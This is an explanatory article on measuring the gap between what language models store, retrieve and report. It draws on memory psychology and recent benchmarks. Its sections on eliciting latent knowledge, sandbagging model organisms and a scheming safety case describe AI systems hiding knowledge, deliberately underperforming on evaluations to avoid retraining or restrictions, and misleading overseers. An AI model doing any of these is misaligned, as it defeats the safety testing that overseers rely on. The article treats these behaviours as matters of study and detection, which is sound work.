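# Measuring the gap between what AI models know and what they say

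## Storing, retrieving and reporting an answer

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions and carries out other tasks by generating text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Researchers usually measure what a model knows by asking it questions and counting the right answers. A low count can mislead them, because ignorance is only one reason for a wrong answer. Similarly, a student who gets an exam question wrong may never have learned the answer, may remember it only after the exam, may have known it but thought it too risky to write down, or may occasionally have failed on purpose. Experimental psychology and forensic testing have methods for distinguishing these cases, and researchers have begun to try them on AI models.

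### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software around the model picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer *a* to a question *q* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

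P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × P(a₃ | q, a₁, a₂) × …

A model's answer depends partly on how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about which well-known band made its live debut at a club called the Boardwalk. The correct answer is Oasis. Suppose a model gives the token "Oasis" a probability of 0.4 and the token "The" a probability of 0.5, and that "The" is equally likely to lead to "The Smiths" or "The Stone Roses". Software that always picks the most likely next token starts with "The" and ends with a wrong band, even though that band's full name had a probability of only 0.25, compared with 0.4 for "Oasis". *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason not to judge a model's knowledge from a single generated answer. Another is that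 the answer can change with the wording of the question.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training that stay fixed while the model answers. Text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The numbers at a given layer and position are called a hidden state. A fact can remain stored in the parameters for months without being used to answer a question. The model computes new hidden states from its parameters for each text it processes.

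The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training a model. In pre-training, developers run the model on billions or trillions of examples and adjust its parameters when its predictions are wrong. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through further training on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Many recent models also learn to generate working text before the final answer. Most developers call this text "thinking" or a "chain of thought".

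Besides reading the text a model generates, researchers can study the model with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property, such as the correctness of an answer, from hidden states. They run the model on many question-and-answer pairs, record the hidden states, and label each answer right or wrong. A linear probe then learns one weight for each number in the hidden state, so that the weighted sum is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on roughly 2,000 questions and tested it on others. The test questions must be separate because a probe that had seen the tested fact in its own training might be supplying the answer itself.

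### Three stages of remembering

Psychologists divide answering from memory into storing, retrieving and reporting. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, distinguished storing from retrieving. Information is available if memory still holds a trace of it, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test. They played high-school students lists of words grouped by category, then gave some students the category names as cues and others blank lines. The students with cues generally recalled more. Both groups had studied in the same way, so the uncued students must have had the extra words in memory too.

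Reporting took longer to attract attention, since many experimenters treated a person's choice to speak or stay silent as noise. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, made it part of the theory. In their model, retrieval delivers a best candidate, and the person assesses the probability *Pₐ* that it is correct. The person gives the answer if *Pₐ* reaches a threshold and otherwise says "I don't know". What sets the threshold is the payoff. If a right answer gains *G* points, a wrong one loses *L*, and silence costs nothing, then answering has an expected value of *PₐG* − (1 − *Pₐ*)*L*. That is positive whenever

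Pₐ > L / (G + L).

If a correct answer gains as much as a wrong answer loses, the confidence threshold for answering is one half. The threshold falls to zero if errors carry no penalty, so the best policy is then to answer every question.

People do adjust in this way, and it changes their scores a good deal. *Metacognitive Control of Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Pansky and Koriat, 2014) summarises one of Koriat and Goldsmith's general-knowledge tests, in which 47% of answers were right when participants had to answer every question. When they could decline, 76% of the answers they gave were right, and the share of all questions they answered correctly fell by only 9 percentage points. The paper also describes two students taking a 100-question multiple-choice exam with five options per question, which deducts a quarter of a point per error. One answers every question and gets 20 wrong.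 The other answers 75, all correctly. Both score 75, and the mark doesn't show what the second student might have answered on the 25 questions left blank.

In *Controlled Processes in Voluntary Remembering*, Koriat, Goldsmith and Halamish (2008) describe the later stages in order: a search guided by cues, an evaluation of what the search retrieves, and a decision on whether to report it and how precisely. They note that the stages probably overlap in practice.

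A language model stores a fact when training encodes it in the parameters. Retrieval is the computation that gets from a question to the stored fact, and reporting is whatever process then determines the output text. These two steps are harder to distinguish in a model than in a person, who can be asked to guess and to rate their confidence separately. A model's next-token probabilities reflect both steps, and post-training changes the same parameters that store the facts. A claim that a model retrieved an answer but did not report it therefore needs evidence beyond the answer the model gave.

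### Four causes of one wrong answer

Imagine four models that all fail the Boardwalk question.

One model never stored the fact. Its training text may not have mentioned the gig, or the model may be too small to hold such details. It answers "The Stone Roses" because that is plausible, and rewording the question will not help.

Another model has stored the fact but fails to retrieve it when asked this question, so it also answers "The Stone Roses". Yet it answers correctly when asked where Oasis played their first gig. Calderon and colleagues use the example to illustrate the reversal curse, the tendency of models to handle a fact in the direction they learned it but not in reverse.

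A model can also retrieve "Oasis" but not report it because of caution. It then outputs "I don't know", or perhaps a vaguer answer such as "a band from Manchester". How cautious a model is depends on its training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers rewarded models for saying "I don't know". Changing the size of that reward shifted the balance between attempting an answer and avoiding errors.

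The last model retrieves "Oasis" but deliberately withholds it. It might produce "The Stone Roses" or "I don't know", so its output can match that of any of the other three models.

An accuracy score gives all four a zero. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the great majority of tests mark an answer 1 or 0, with no credit for admitted uncertainty. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, the penalty *L* is zero, so a model that maximises its score should always guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is why confident false statements persist in language models. This scoring also makes diagnosis harder, because a guess by a model that never stored the fact looks the same as a guess by one that failed to retrieve it. If a zero is about equally probable under each cause, then by Bayes' rule observing one barely changes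 the odds between them.

Better-designed tests separate some of the causes but not others. To distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it doesn't retrieve, Calderon and colleagues give it the passage that originally led up to the fact. They exclude responses in which the model doesn't attempt an answer, so their results mostly don't show caution. If a model deliberately withheld an answer under every prompt, they would classify the fact as never stored.

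### What "know" means here

Both research groups define knowledge by performance. For Calderon and colleagues, a model encodes a fact (or "stores" it, in the vocabulary used here) if it gives the right answer more than half the time on at least one task that recreates the original context. It knows the fact only if it meets the same threshold on each of four questions, two in each direction. Gekhman and colleagues pair every correct answer to a question with every incorrect one and compute the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. For example, two correct wordings and three wrong answers make six pairs, and if the correct wording scores higher in five of them, the model's knowledge for that question is 5/6. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe, and in their experiments measured knowledge was higher with the probe.

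A model can know a fact by one definition and not by another, so a claim that it "knows" something is incomplete without a description of the test. The word means only that, under the test's conditions, the model produces the right answer or ranks it above the alternatives. It doesn't imply that the model has beliefs or conscious experience.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Latent knowledge is knowledge that a model has but does not show in its ordinary answers. The phrase comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety. Its example is a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor inside the system takes in a camera's view of the vault and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted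 video looks good to people. Some of those actions keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and put a false picture in front of the camera, so the video looks just as good.

Christiano and colleagues argue that in the bad case the predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering, because the tampering affects what the camera shows afterwards. An obvious plan for getting that information out is to train an extra component, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal computations. People can supply the right answers for simple scenes and hope that the reporter stays honest on hard ones.

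The plan can fail because two different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. The two agree on every scene that people understand. They give different answers only when the video misleads people, and nobody has correct labels to train on for those scenes. If the people labelling the simple scenes make occasional mistakes, training will even favour the human simulator, because it copies those mistakes.

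Translating an AI's model of the world into a human one may itself be hard. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes this as the core difficulty. A predictor might track what is at every point in space but have no single variable for "where the diamond is".

This is a failure of reporting, and it does not require any intent to deceive. It differs from the Boardwalk case, where the grader can look up the answer. Experiments on facts with an answer key can show that a method recovers stored knowledge, but they do not guarantee that the method will work when people cannot check the answer.

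### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, though definitions differ over how much intent the word implies. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes models that strategically underperform. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires only that a model perform below its capabilities, "potentially to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions". IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* suggests that a model might do so if it recognises a test of dangerous abilities and a high score could lead to retraining or withdrawal from use. Models have underperformed when told to, and in some contrived scenarios without being told.

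*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives a workable definition of "deliberate" underperformance that experimenters can check in a machine. It studies model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a known behaviour so that they can test ways of detecting it. The models in this study did badly on a test unless the prompt contained a password. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password, which could not help with the task. The gain proves that the model already had the ability, but not that it was underperforming strategically. Taylor and colleagues call their models an imperfect proxy for systems that might underperform in pursuit of a goal.

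They also distinguish elicitation from detection, which are easy to confuse. Elicitation is meant to bring out a model's full ability, whatever was suppressing it, while detection is meant to show that the model was sandbagging, without wrongly flagging models that merely answered badly.

### Why the cause matters

Each cause needs a different fix. Calderon and colleagues suggest larger models or broader training data for facts that a model never stored, and better post-training and more thinking before the answer for facts it stored but fails to retrieve. Changing the rewards reduces excess caution, but in a model that lacks the facts, the same change will mostly produce more false statements. Deliberate withholding is worse than a gap in one subject because it also casts doubt on the model's other test results.

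Underestimating a model's abilities matters most in safety testing, where a low score suggests the model is less dangerous. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities, such as skill in cyberattacks, to decide how many safeguards a model needs. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, may be deployed with too few. Failed retrieval and caution can cause the same underestimate without any deception.

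Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming rests on this kind of inference. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, and this one argues that the models lack the abilities needed for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that their developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that the argument depends heavily on behavioural tests. On situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, the reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that current models do not reliably display the specific behaviours tested. Concluding that the models cannot display them would require ruling out other explanations for the failures.

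That case depends partly on how hard the testers tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities describes only a testing configuration if it leaves out the elicitation method. It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on tasks where a model acts over many steps. On some of these tasks, changing the elicitation affected the results much more than switching to a different version of the model.

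## Facts that are stored but that a question fails to reach

### Available and accessible words

Tulving and Pearlstone used category names as cues to measure how many words can be available in memory without being accessible. They tested 929 students on nine lists of 12, 24 or 48 words, with one, two or four words per category. A tape recording played each category name followed by its words, such as "crimes" and then "treason" and "theft". The students knew they had to remember only the words. They did not know that, at the test, half of them would get the category names and the other half only blank lines.

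The category names helped most on the 48-word list, which had one word per category. Students recalled about 16 words without the names and about 35 with them, a gain of 126%. On a 12-word list with three categories, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

A student given the cue "crimes" might guess "theft" without remembering it from the list, so Tulving and Pearlstone estimated how many correct words to expect from luck. On one 24-word list, students with cues wrote down 3.1 more words than students without. Using word-association norms, they expected about 5% of those extra words, or 0.16 of a word, to match the list by luck. Students with cues got 1.7 more words correct, more than ten times the gain expected from luck.

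Everyone then took a second test with the category names provided. Students who had the names both times averaged 21.2 words on each test, so repeating the test did not by itself improve recall. Students who had started with blank lines improved on eight of the nine lists, but still recalled slightly fewer words than the others.

The names worked by helping students reach more categories, that is, recall at least one word from them. Once students had reached a category, they recalled the same number of words from it with or without the names, an average of 2.32 for the lists with several words per category.

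If someone recalls a word when given a cue, memory held that word, but failing to recall it does not show that the word was gone, because a better cue might have worked. Koriat (2000) describes a 1967 experiment in which Tulving had people study one list and take three recall tests in a row. Only about half the words were recalled on all three tests. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on forgetting and concludes that failing to retrieve something once is poor evidence of permanent loss.

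### Cues that match the learning

A cue can be closely related to a word and still fail to bring it back. Thomson and Tulving (1970), in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, proposed the encoding specificity hypothesis: a cue gives access to a memory only if it was part of how the person learned the item. On the rival view, a strong existing association, such as the one between "white" and "black", should help recall regardless of what happened during learning.

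To separate the two, they had students study words beside weakly related ones, such as "BLACK" beside "train". In one experiment, students who saw the same weak cues at the test recalled 18.3 of 24 words. When the test unexpectedly offered strong cues that the students had not studied, such as "white", they recalled only about 5.5, no better than the 7.1 that students recalled with no cues. But strong cues helped students who had studied the words alone, raising their recall from about 11 words to between 16 and 17.

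The results didn't fully support the strict hypothesis. In an earlier experiment, strong cues had helped a little even after students had studied weak ones (13.9 words recalled, against 10.7 with no cue). Thomson and Tulving suspected that some students had ignored the weak cues while studying. In a third experiment, students who studied strong cues and were then given weak ones recalled almost nothing. Thomson and Tulving admitted that this asymmetry fitted the rival view somewhat better, and claimed only that the evidence as a whole favored their hypothesis. A safer version is that a cue works better the more closely it matches how the person learned the item.

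A cue that matches a memory can still fail to retrieve it if the cue is linked to too many other memories. Wheeler and Gabbert (2017) describe this problem, called cue overload, in *Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate Recall*. The best cues are both matched and distinctive. They cite experiments in which people made up three cues for each word while studying up to 600 words, and recalled about 90% of the words when given those cues in an immediate test. With three cues that someone else had made up, people recalled 17%.

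### A benchmark for stored facts

Training is a language model's closest equivalent to a study session, and the text in which a fact appeared is its closest equivalent to a studied cue. Calderon and colleagues used this idea to build WikiProfile, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that covers 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. An automated pipeline picked the facts, wrote ten questions about each, and used web search to discard questions with more than one defensible answer.

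One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another group, Friends Again. Two of the ten questions about this fact test whether the model has stored it. One gives the model the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and asks it to continue. The other gives the same passage, then asks for the bassist's name. Base models learn by continuing text, so the first format is close to how the fact appeared in their training. The second is included because assistants often continue a text in some other reasonable way.

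Four more questions test knowledge by leaving out the passage. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, one in wording close to Wikipedia's and one as an ordinary person might phrase it. Two reverse questions give Paterson's name and ask for the band. Multiple-choice versions of these four bring the total to ten.

The model answers each question eight times, and another model grades the answers. A question's grade is the number of right answers divided by the number of right and wrong ones:

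g(q) = right / (right + wrong)

A grade above 0.5 is a pass. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of the two storage questions, and as known if it passes all four knowledge questions. Calderon and colleagues run the storage tests with thinking turned off, since a model that thinks first might work the answer out. They run the knowledge tests with and without thinking, which gives five profiles.

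| Profile | Stored | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

Suppose a model continues the passage correctly in 3 of 8 attempts, but names Paterson in 7 of 8 when the passage ends in a question. Passing one of these two tests is enough, so the fact counts as stored. Without the passage, the model names Paterson in 8 and 7 attempts on the two direct questions but names the band in only 2 and 3 attempts on the two reverse questions, so it doesn't count as knowing the fact without thinking.

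If the model is then allowed to think, and its scores on the reverse questions rise to 6 and 5 while its direct scores hold up, the profile is recall with thinking. If either reverse score rises only to 4, the profile is recall failure, because a grade of exactly 0.5 is not a pass. A model that passed all four questions at the first attempt would show direct recall. One that failed both storage tests would normally count as an encoding failure, but if it passed all four knowledge questions after thinking, Calderon and colleagues call this inference without encoding. They regard such answers as less reliable, though the storage tests may have missed the fact.

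### What the models stored and recalled

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models: the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini-3 and Gemini-2.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, and four sizes of Gemma3, an open-weight family from Google. These are some of the results, as percentages of all facts.

| Model | Stored | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Stored but not recalled |
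|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 97.5 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 stored 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all facts despite having stored them. Thinking recovered more than half of those. Across the models trained to think before answering, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that they stored but could not recall without thinking.

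Model size mostly affected whether facts were stored. The share of encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest Gemma3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to 23% in the largest, with 27 billion. The share of facts stored but not recalled rose over the same range, because the larger models had stored more facts that they could fail to recall.

The 98% is a share of facts taken from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, not of human knowledge as a whole. Developers very probably include these paragraphs in training data, and the pipeline was meant to pick facts that even small models had a chance of storing. The results also describe models available by early 2026, and newer ones may recall more. In October 2026, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), which tests what happens when a model receives the first token of the answer, still cited this study for the claim that recall is what limits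 frontier models.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall stored facts more often when they were about obscure subjects. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. The model stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it stored, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. It could usually produce an obscure fact when it had the original passage. Earlier researchers had mostly attributed errors about obscure subjects to limited capacity.

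GPT-5 also had more trouble recalling stored facts when the question was reversed. It passed both direct questions on 82.9% of the facts it stored, and both reverse questions on 74%. The storage tests ask for the same name as the direct questions, which might bias this comparison. Calderon and colleagues therefore repeated it on all facts, stored or not, and separately for each type of answer, such as people or places, and found that reverse questions were still harder.

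With multiple-choice questions, the disadvantage disappeared. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well. This result shows that the model stores the fact in some form, but not that it stores a link from Paterson to the band. A reverse question with options gives the model the name "Love and Money", which it can check using the forward link from the band to its bassist. Calderon and colleagues' conclusion that models learn the link in both directions, and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall, is therefore too strong.

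Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions that borrowed Wikipedia's phrasing with casual rewordings, and none showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. This only partly fits encoding specificity, since a strict version would predict an advantage for the original phrasing. A likely reason is that a student in Toronto heard "treason" once, beside one category name, whereas a model may have been trained on many documents that word the same fact differently, though most of them would still introduce the band before its bassist.

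### Whether the passage gives the answer away

Recalling a fact when given a cue suggests that the fact was already stored. This inference is in one way safer for models than for people, because a model answers every question with the same fixed parameters. Tulving and Pearlstone had to assume that their two groups of people had stored equally much, and when the same person is tested twice, the first test can change what they remember on the second.

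The passage, however, gives a model much more information than a category name does. The median passage has about 100 words, and a model with broad knowledge might use them to guess the missing name without having stored the fact. The pipeline was designed to exclude such cases. For example, its instructions reject "South Africa" as the missing end of a sentence about an airline based in Johannesburg, since anyone can supply it without knowing the airline. After three rounds of checks, 12,031 of 33,709 candidate answers remained, and the pipeline drew the final facts from these.

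But a language model made those judgements, and it may be wrong about what is hard to guess. Tulving and Pearlstone quantified guessing, and a similar estimate for WikiProfile would be valuable. The results offer a rough substitute: Gemma3-1B, which writes fluent English, got the same passages but passed a storage test on only 14% of the facts, so fluency and the passages aren't enough to produce most of the answers. A stronger model might infer more from the passages, and this result doesn't show how much.

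Another check is to require more consistent answers. When Calderon and colleagues raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99, which with eight attempts means no wrong answers, the best models still counted as storing nearly all the facts. Guesses at an obscure bassist's name would tend to vary between attempts, but a model might repeat the same guess at a year or a nationality. Storage is therefore the best explanation for most of the facts, though an unknown but probably small share are good guesses.

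### A gap built into the rules

The difference between "one pass out of two" and "four out of four" would produce a gap even if the passage gave no help whatsoever. Take a model that has an 85% chance of passing each question, independently of the others. It would store

1 − 0.15² ≈ 98%

of the facts and know

0.85⁴ ≈ 52%.

These numbers aren't far from the real ones for GPT-5.2, though no question in this imaginary test is harder than any other.

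The same arithmetic can reproduce the pattern for rare facts. If the chance of passing a question is 95% for popular facts and 80% for rare ones, the storage rates are 99.8% and 96%, while the knowledge rates are 81% and 41%. The gap is about 4 points for storage and 40 for knowledge, purely because the storage rule pushes both groups close to 100% and the knowledge rule pulls them apart. This calculation treats questions about the same fact as independent. In practice, a model that passes one is likely to pass the others, so the true distortion is smaller, though its size is hard to judge from the profiles alone.

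Calderon and colleagues chose these rules deliberately. One success is enough to show that the model has stored a fact, and they argue that real knowledge should survive a change of phrasing or direction. Both points are reasonable, and the main patterns also held at five other pass marks. But changing the pass mark doesn't remove the difference between requiring "any" and requiring "all".

GPT-5 knew about 65% of the facts it stored when it had to pass all four questions, but 83% when it had to pass only the two direct ones. About half of its shortfall therefore comes from also requiring the reverse direction. When the largest models answered without thinking, 40–50% of the facts that failed the knowledge test failed only on the reverse questions, and 15–30% failed in both directions. The models could therefore state most of the failed facts in one direction.

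Some comparisons avoid this problem because both sides are scored by the same rule. Direct and reverse questions each come in pairs that a model must pass together, so the 9-point gap between them in GPT-5 does not come from the way passes are counted. The same is true of scores on the four questions with and without thinking. The cleanest way to measure the effect of the passage itself would be to compare the single grade on the question that follows the passage with the single grade on the direct question asked without it.

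How the benchmark adds up its totals doesn't affect how to explain a single wrong answer. If a model reliably names Paterson after reading the passage but not when given only the question, ignorance is a poor explanation for the failure.

### Whether thinking retrieves or reasons

Thinking helps with problems that have several steps, but it is less obvious why it should help a model recall a single fact, such as the name of a bassist. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make answers more varied, so that one is occasionally right. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, for example by reasoning that a new Manchester band in the 1990s would probably have played at the Boardwalk. Or it might help the model retrieve the stored fact.

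More varied answers should make a model right occasionally but not reliably. Models trained to think became more consistently right when thinking was on, so variety can't be the main cause of their improvement. The Gemma3 models have no such training and think only when prompted to. With thinking, the three larger Gemma3 models got at least one answer right more often, but they were reliably right less often. Variety may explain most of the effect of thinking in those three models.

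To decide between inference and retrieval, Calderon and colleagues compared stored facts with facts that had failed both storage tests. In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts but less than 20% of the others. Retrieval would explain this difference, since a model can't retrieve what it hasn't stored. But the researchers acknowledge that inference could explain part of the difference too, because a model that never stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. They prefer retrieval as the simpler explanation for questions that take only one step.

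*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested three models with thinking switched on and off, using two sets of 1,000 factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. The study drew up to 100 answers per question and measured the share of questions with at least one right answer. Thinking raised this share for every model on both sets, in some cases nearly doubling it. The advantage often widened as the number of attempts grew, whereas it should have shrunk if thinking only made likely answers likelier. Thinking also helped no more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, although it should have if its main use were to break a question into steps. This second comparison is weak because there were few complex questions.

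A follow-up experiment replaced the thinking of one model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less. Since the filler contains no reasoning, the gain must come from the extra computation the model performs when it processes more tokens. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, filler longer than about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

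The content of the thinking also mattered. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking switched off. This short list recovered most of the benefit of thinking over repeated attempts, and it clearly beat filler of the same length. The facts in effect act as retrieval cues. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming and compare it to the way one idea brings related ideas to a person's mind.

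One of their examples shows how hard it is to separate retrieval from reasoning. The model was asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking off, it gave a wrong name. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It also answered correctly when given the list without the entry that named him as the tenth. Recalling nine kings may well help the model retrieve the tenth, but going through them in order is also a way to work out who comes next. The researchers removed statements that tied the answer to the question, but not every mention of the answer, so some lists may have contained the right name and the model only had to pick it out.

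Training can make this kind of thinking more productive. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, trivia questions and rewarded it for correct final answers. Its score on new questions from the same collection rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. It also rose by 4.2 points on a set of real Google queries, and by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points on the much harder SimpleQA. When the trained model correctly answered a question the original had missed, it often just stated the right answer earlier in its thinking. Its reasoning was not visibly better, and Ma and Hewitt remark that it sometimes seems to guess more accurately.

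Thinking helps models retrieve stored facts, both through extra computation and through cues the models generate themselves. But a correct answer after thinking doesn't alone prove that the model retrieved the fact, so the passage test is still needed to show that the model had stored it.

Even a model that answers wrongly after thinking may still know the fact, because the cues it writes for itself can be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in the model's thinking against web searches. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were right when every fact in the thinking was true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Much of that difference arises because hard questions produce both false facts in the thinking and wrong answers. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the gap was smaller but remained.

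## Recognising an answer without being able to produce it

### Why recognition is usually easier

A model that fails to produce an answer, even after thinking, may still recognise it when someone presents it, as people often can. For example, a student who cannot name the band that made its debut at the Boardwalk may immediately spot "Oasis" in a list of four.

Generation–recognition theory, long an influential account of memory, splits recall into two steps to explain why people can recognise answers they can't recall. A person generates candidate answers, then recognises the right one among them. A recognition test supplies the candidates, so only the second step remains. The theory also predicts that people can recognise anything they can recall, because recognition is part of recall. If that were true, recognition would set an upper limit on recall, and recognition tests would come close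 to measuring what is stored in memory.

Guessing complicates the comparison. Someone who knows nothing scores about 25% on questions with four options, but almost nothing on a request to name an obscure bassist. To correct for this, suppose that a person knows a share *p* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest among *m* options. The expected score *s* is then

s = p + (1 − p) / m,

and solving for *p* gives

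p = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

Correcting for guessing lowers a score of 70% on four-option questions to 60%. The five-option exam described earlier applies the same correction by deducting a quarter of a point per error. A blind guess gains one point a fifth of the time and loses a quarter of a point otherwise, so it averages zero.

The formula treats knowledge as all or nothing. A person who can rule out two of the four options on every question, and guesses between the other two, scores 50%. The formula converts that to 33%, though the person did not fully know any of the answers. It also assumes that guesses are spread evenly across the options, whereas models often choose some option letters more than others.

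### Words that people recalled but did not recognise

*Encoding specificity revisited* (2012) describes Tulving and Thomson's 1973 test of the theory's prediction. People studied pairs of weakly related words, such as "whisky–WATER", and tried to remember the word in capitals, the target. They then saw a new word strongly linked to the target, such as "lake", and wrote down six words it brought to mind. These often included the target. Next they circled any words on their own lists that they recognised from the study phase. Finally they saw the first word of each pair again and tried to recall the target.

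People recognised only 24% of the targets they had written down themselves, but then recalled 63% of the targets when given the original cues. The two percentages cover somewhat different words, since not everyone generated every target, and people may have been too cautious about circling. Even so, people recalled words they had just failed to recognise, which the theory rules out.

The result fits the encoding specificity hypothesis. People who studied "water" beside "whisky" stored it as something to drink, while "lake" suggested water to swim in, so "water" became a poor cue for the original memory. Recognition varied widely between words. People recognised "queen" and "cut" more than half the time but never "cold", "light" or "water", though at least 13 people had generated each of these.

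*Encoding specificity revisited* also reports new experiments on whether such shifts in meaning explain the failures. In the first, the studied cue and the new cue were either matched (both similar in meaning to the target, or both contrasting with it) or mismatched. Students recognised 46% of the generated targets in one matched condition and 53% in the other, compared with 32% and 46% in the two mismatched conditions. Shifts in meaning therefore seem to be only part of the explanation.

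Recognition keeps its usual advantage over recall when the recall test gives no cue. *When is recall higher than recognition?*, which reports an early experiment where cued recall also beat recognition, notes that recall without cues would have fallen below recognition. In a recognition test, the item itself is the cue, and it can be a poor match for the memory. Recognition is therefore another way of retrieving a memory, often a better one than recall, but it doesn't directly measure what memory holds.

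### Facts that models can verify but not state

In language models, the closest equivalent to recognition is verification, which means judging whether a proposed answer is correct. A model may do better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?", and researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) observed this gap as it formed. They trained eight open-weight models on 150 facts, each phrased in ten ways. The facts were invented, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, so the models could not have known them already. After each pass through the training text, the researchers asked the models to state the facts, to confirm right answers and to reject wrong ones.

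A model that always answers "yes" would confirm every right answer. Davidson and colleagues therefore define useful verification as higher accuracy than a model would get by always giving the more common verdict. A model has to beat 50% if half the proposed answers are wrong, and 90% if one in ten is wrong.

Verification improved before generation in every model family. At some points in training, the models verified answers well above chance while stating almost none of them. More training usually closed the gap, though it never closed in one small model, Phi-4 Mini. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, generation collapsed, while verification declined gradually and levelled off higher.

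In a third experiment, Davidson and colleagues changed the answers and trained the models on the new versions. The models then gave the new answer, but often confirmed both the new and old answers. A "yes" can therefore show that a model has stored an answer, but not that the model would now give it.

Commercial models showed a similar pattern on real facts. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither verify nor state answers about events with little coverage. With more coverage they could verify answers, and with more still they could also state them. The researchers inferred how much coverage each event had received because they could not see the training data.

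Verification is easier partly because the model only has to choose between two outputs, while producing a name may require getting several tokens right. Verification may also need less information. A faint link between Hoibalbali and the disease could be enough to pick it over another remedy, but too weak to produce the name. The difficulty also depends on how plausible the wrong candidates are. For example, "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

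### When recall scores fall and recognition scores hold

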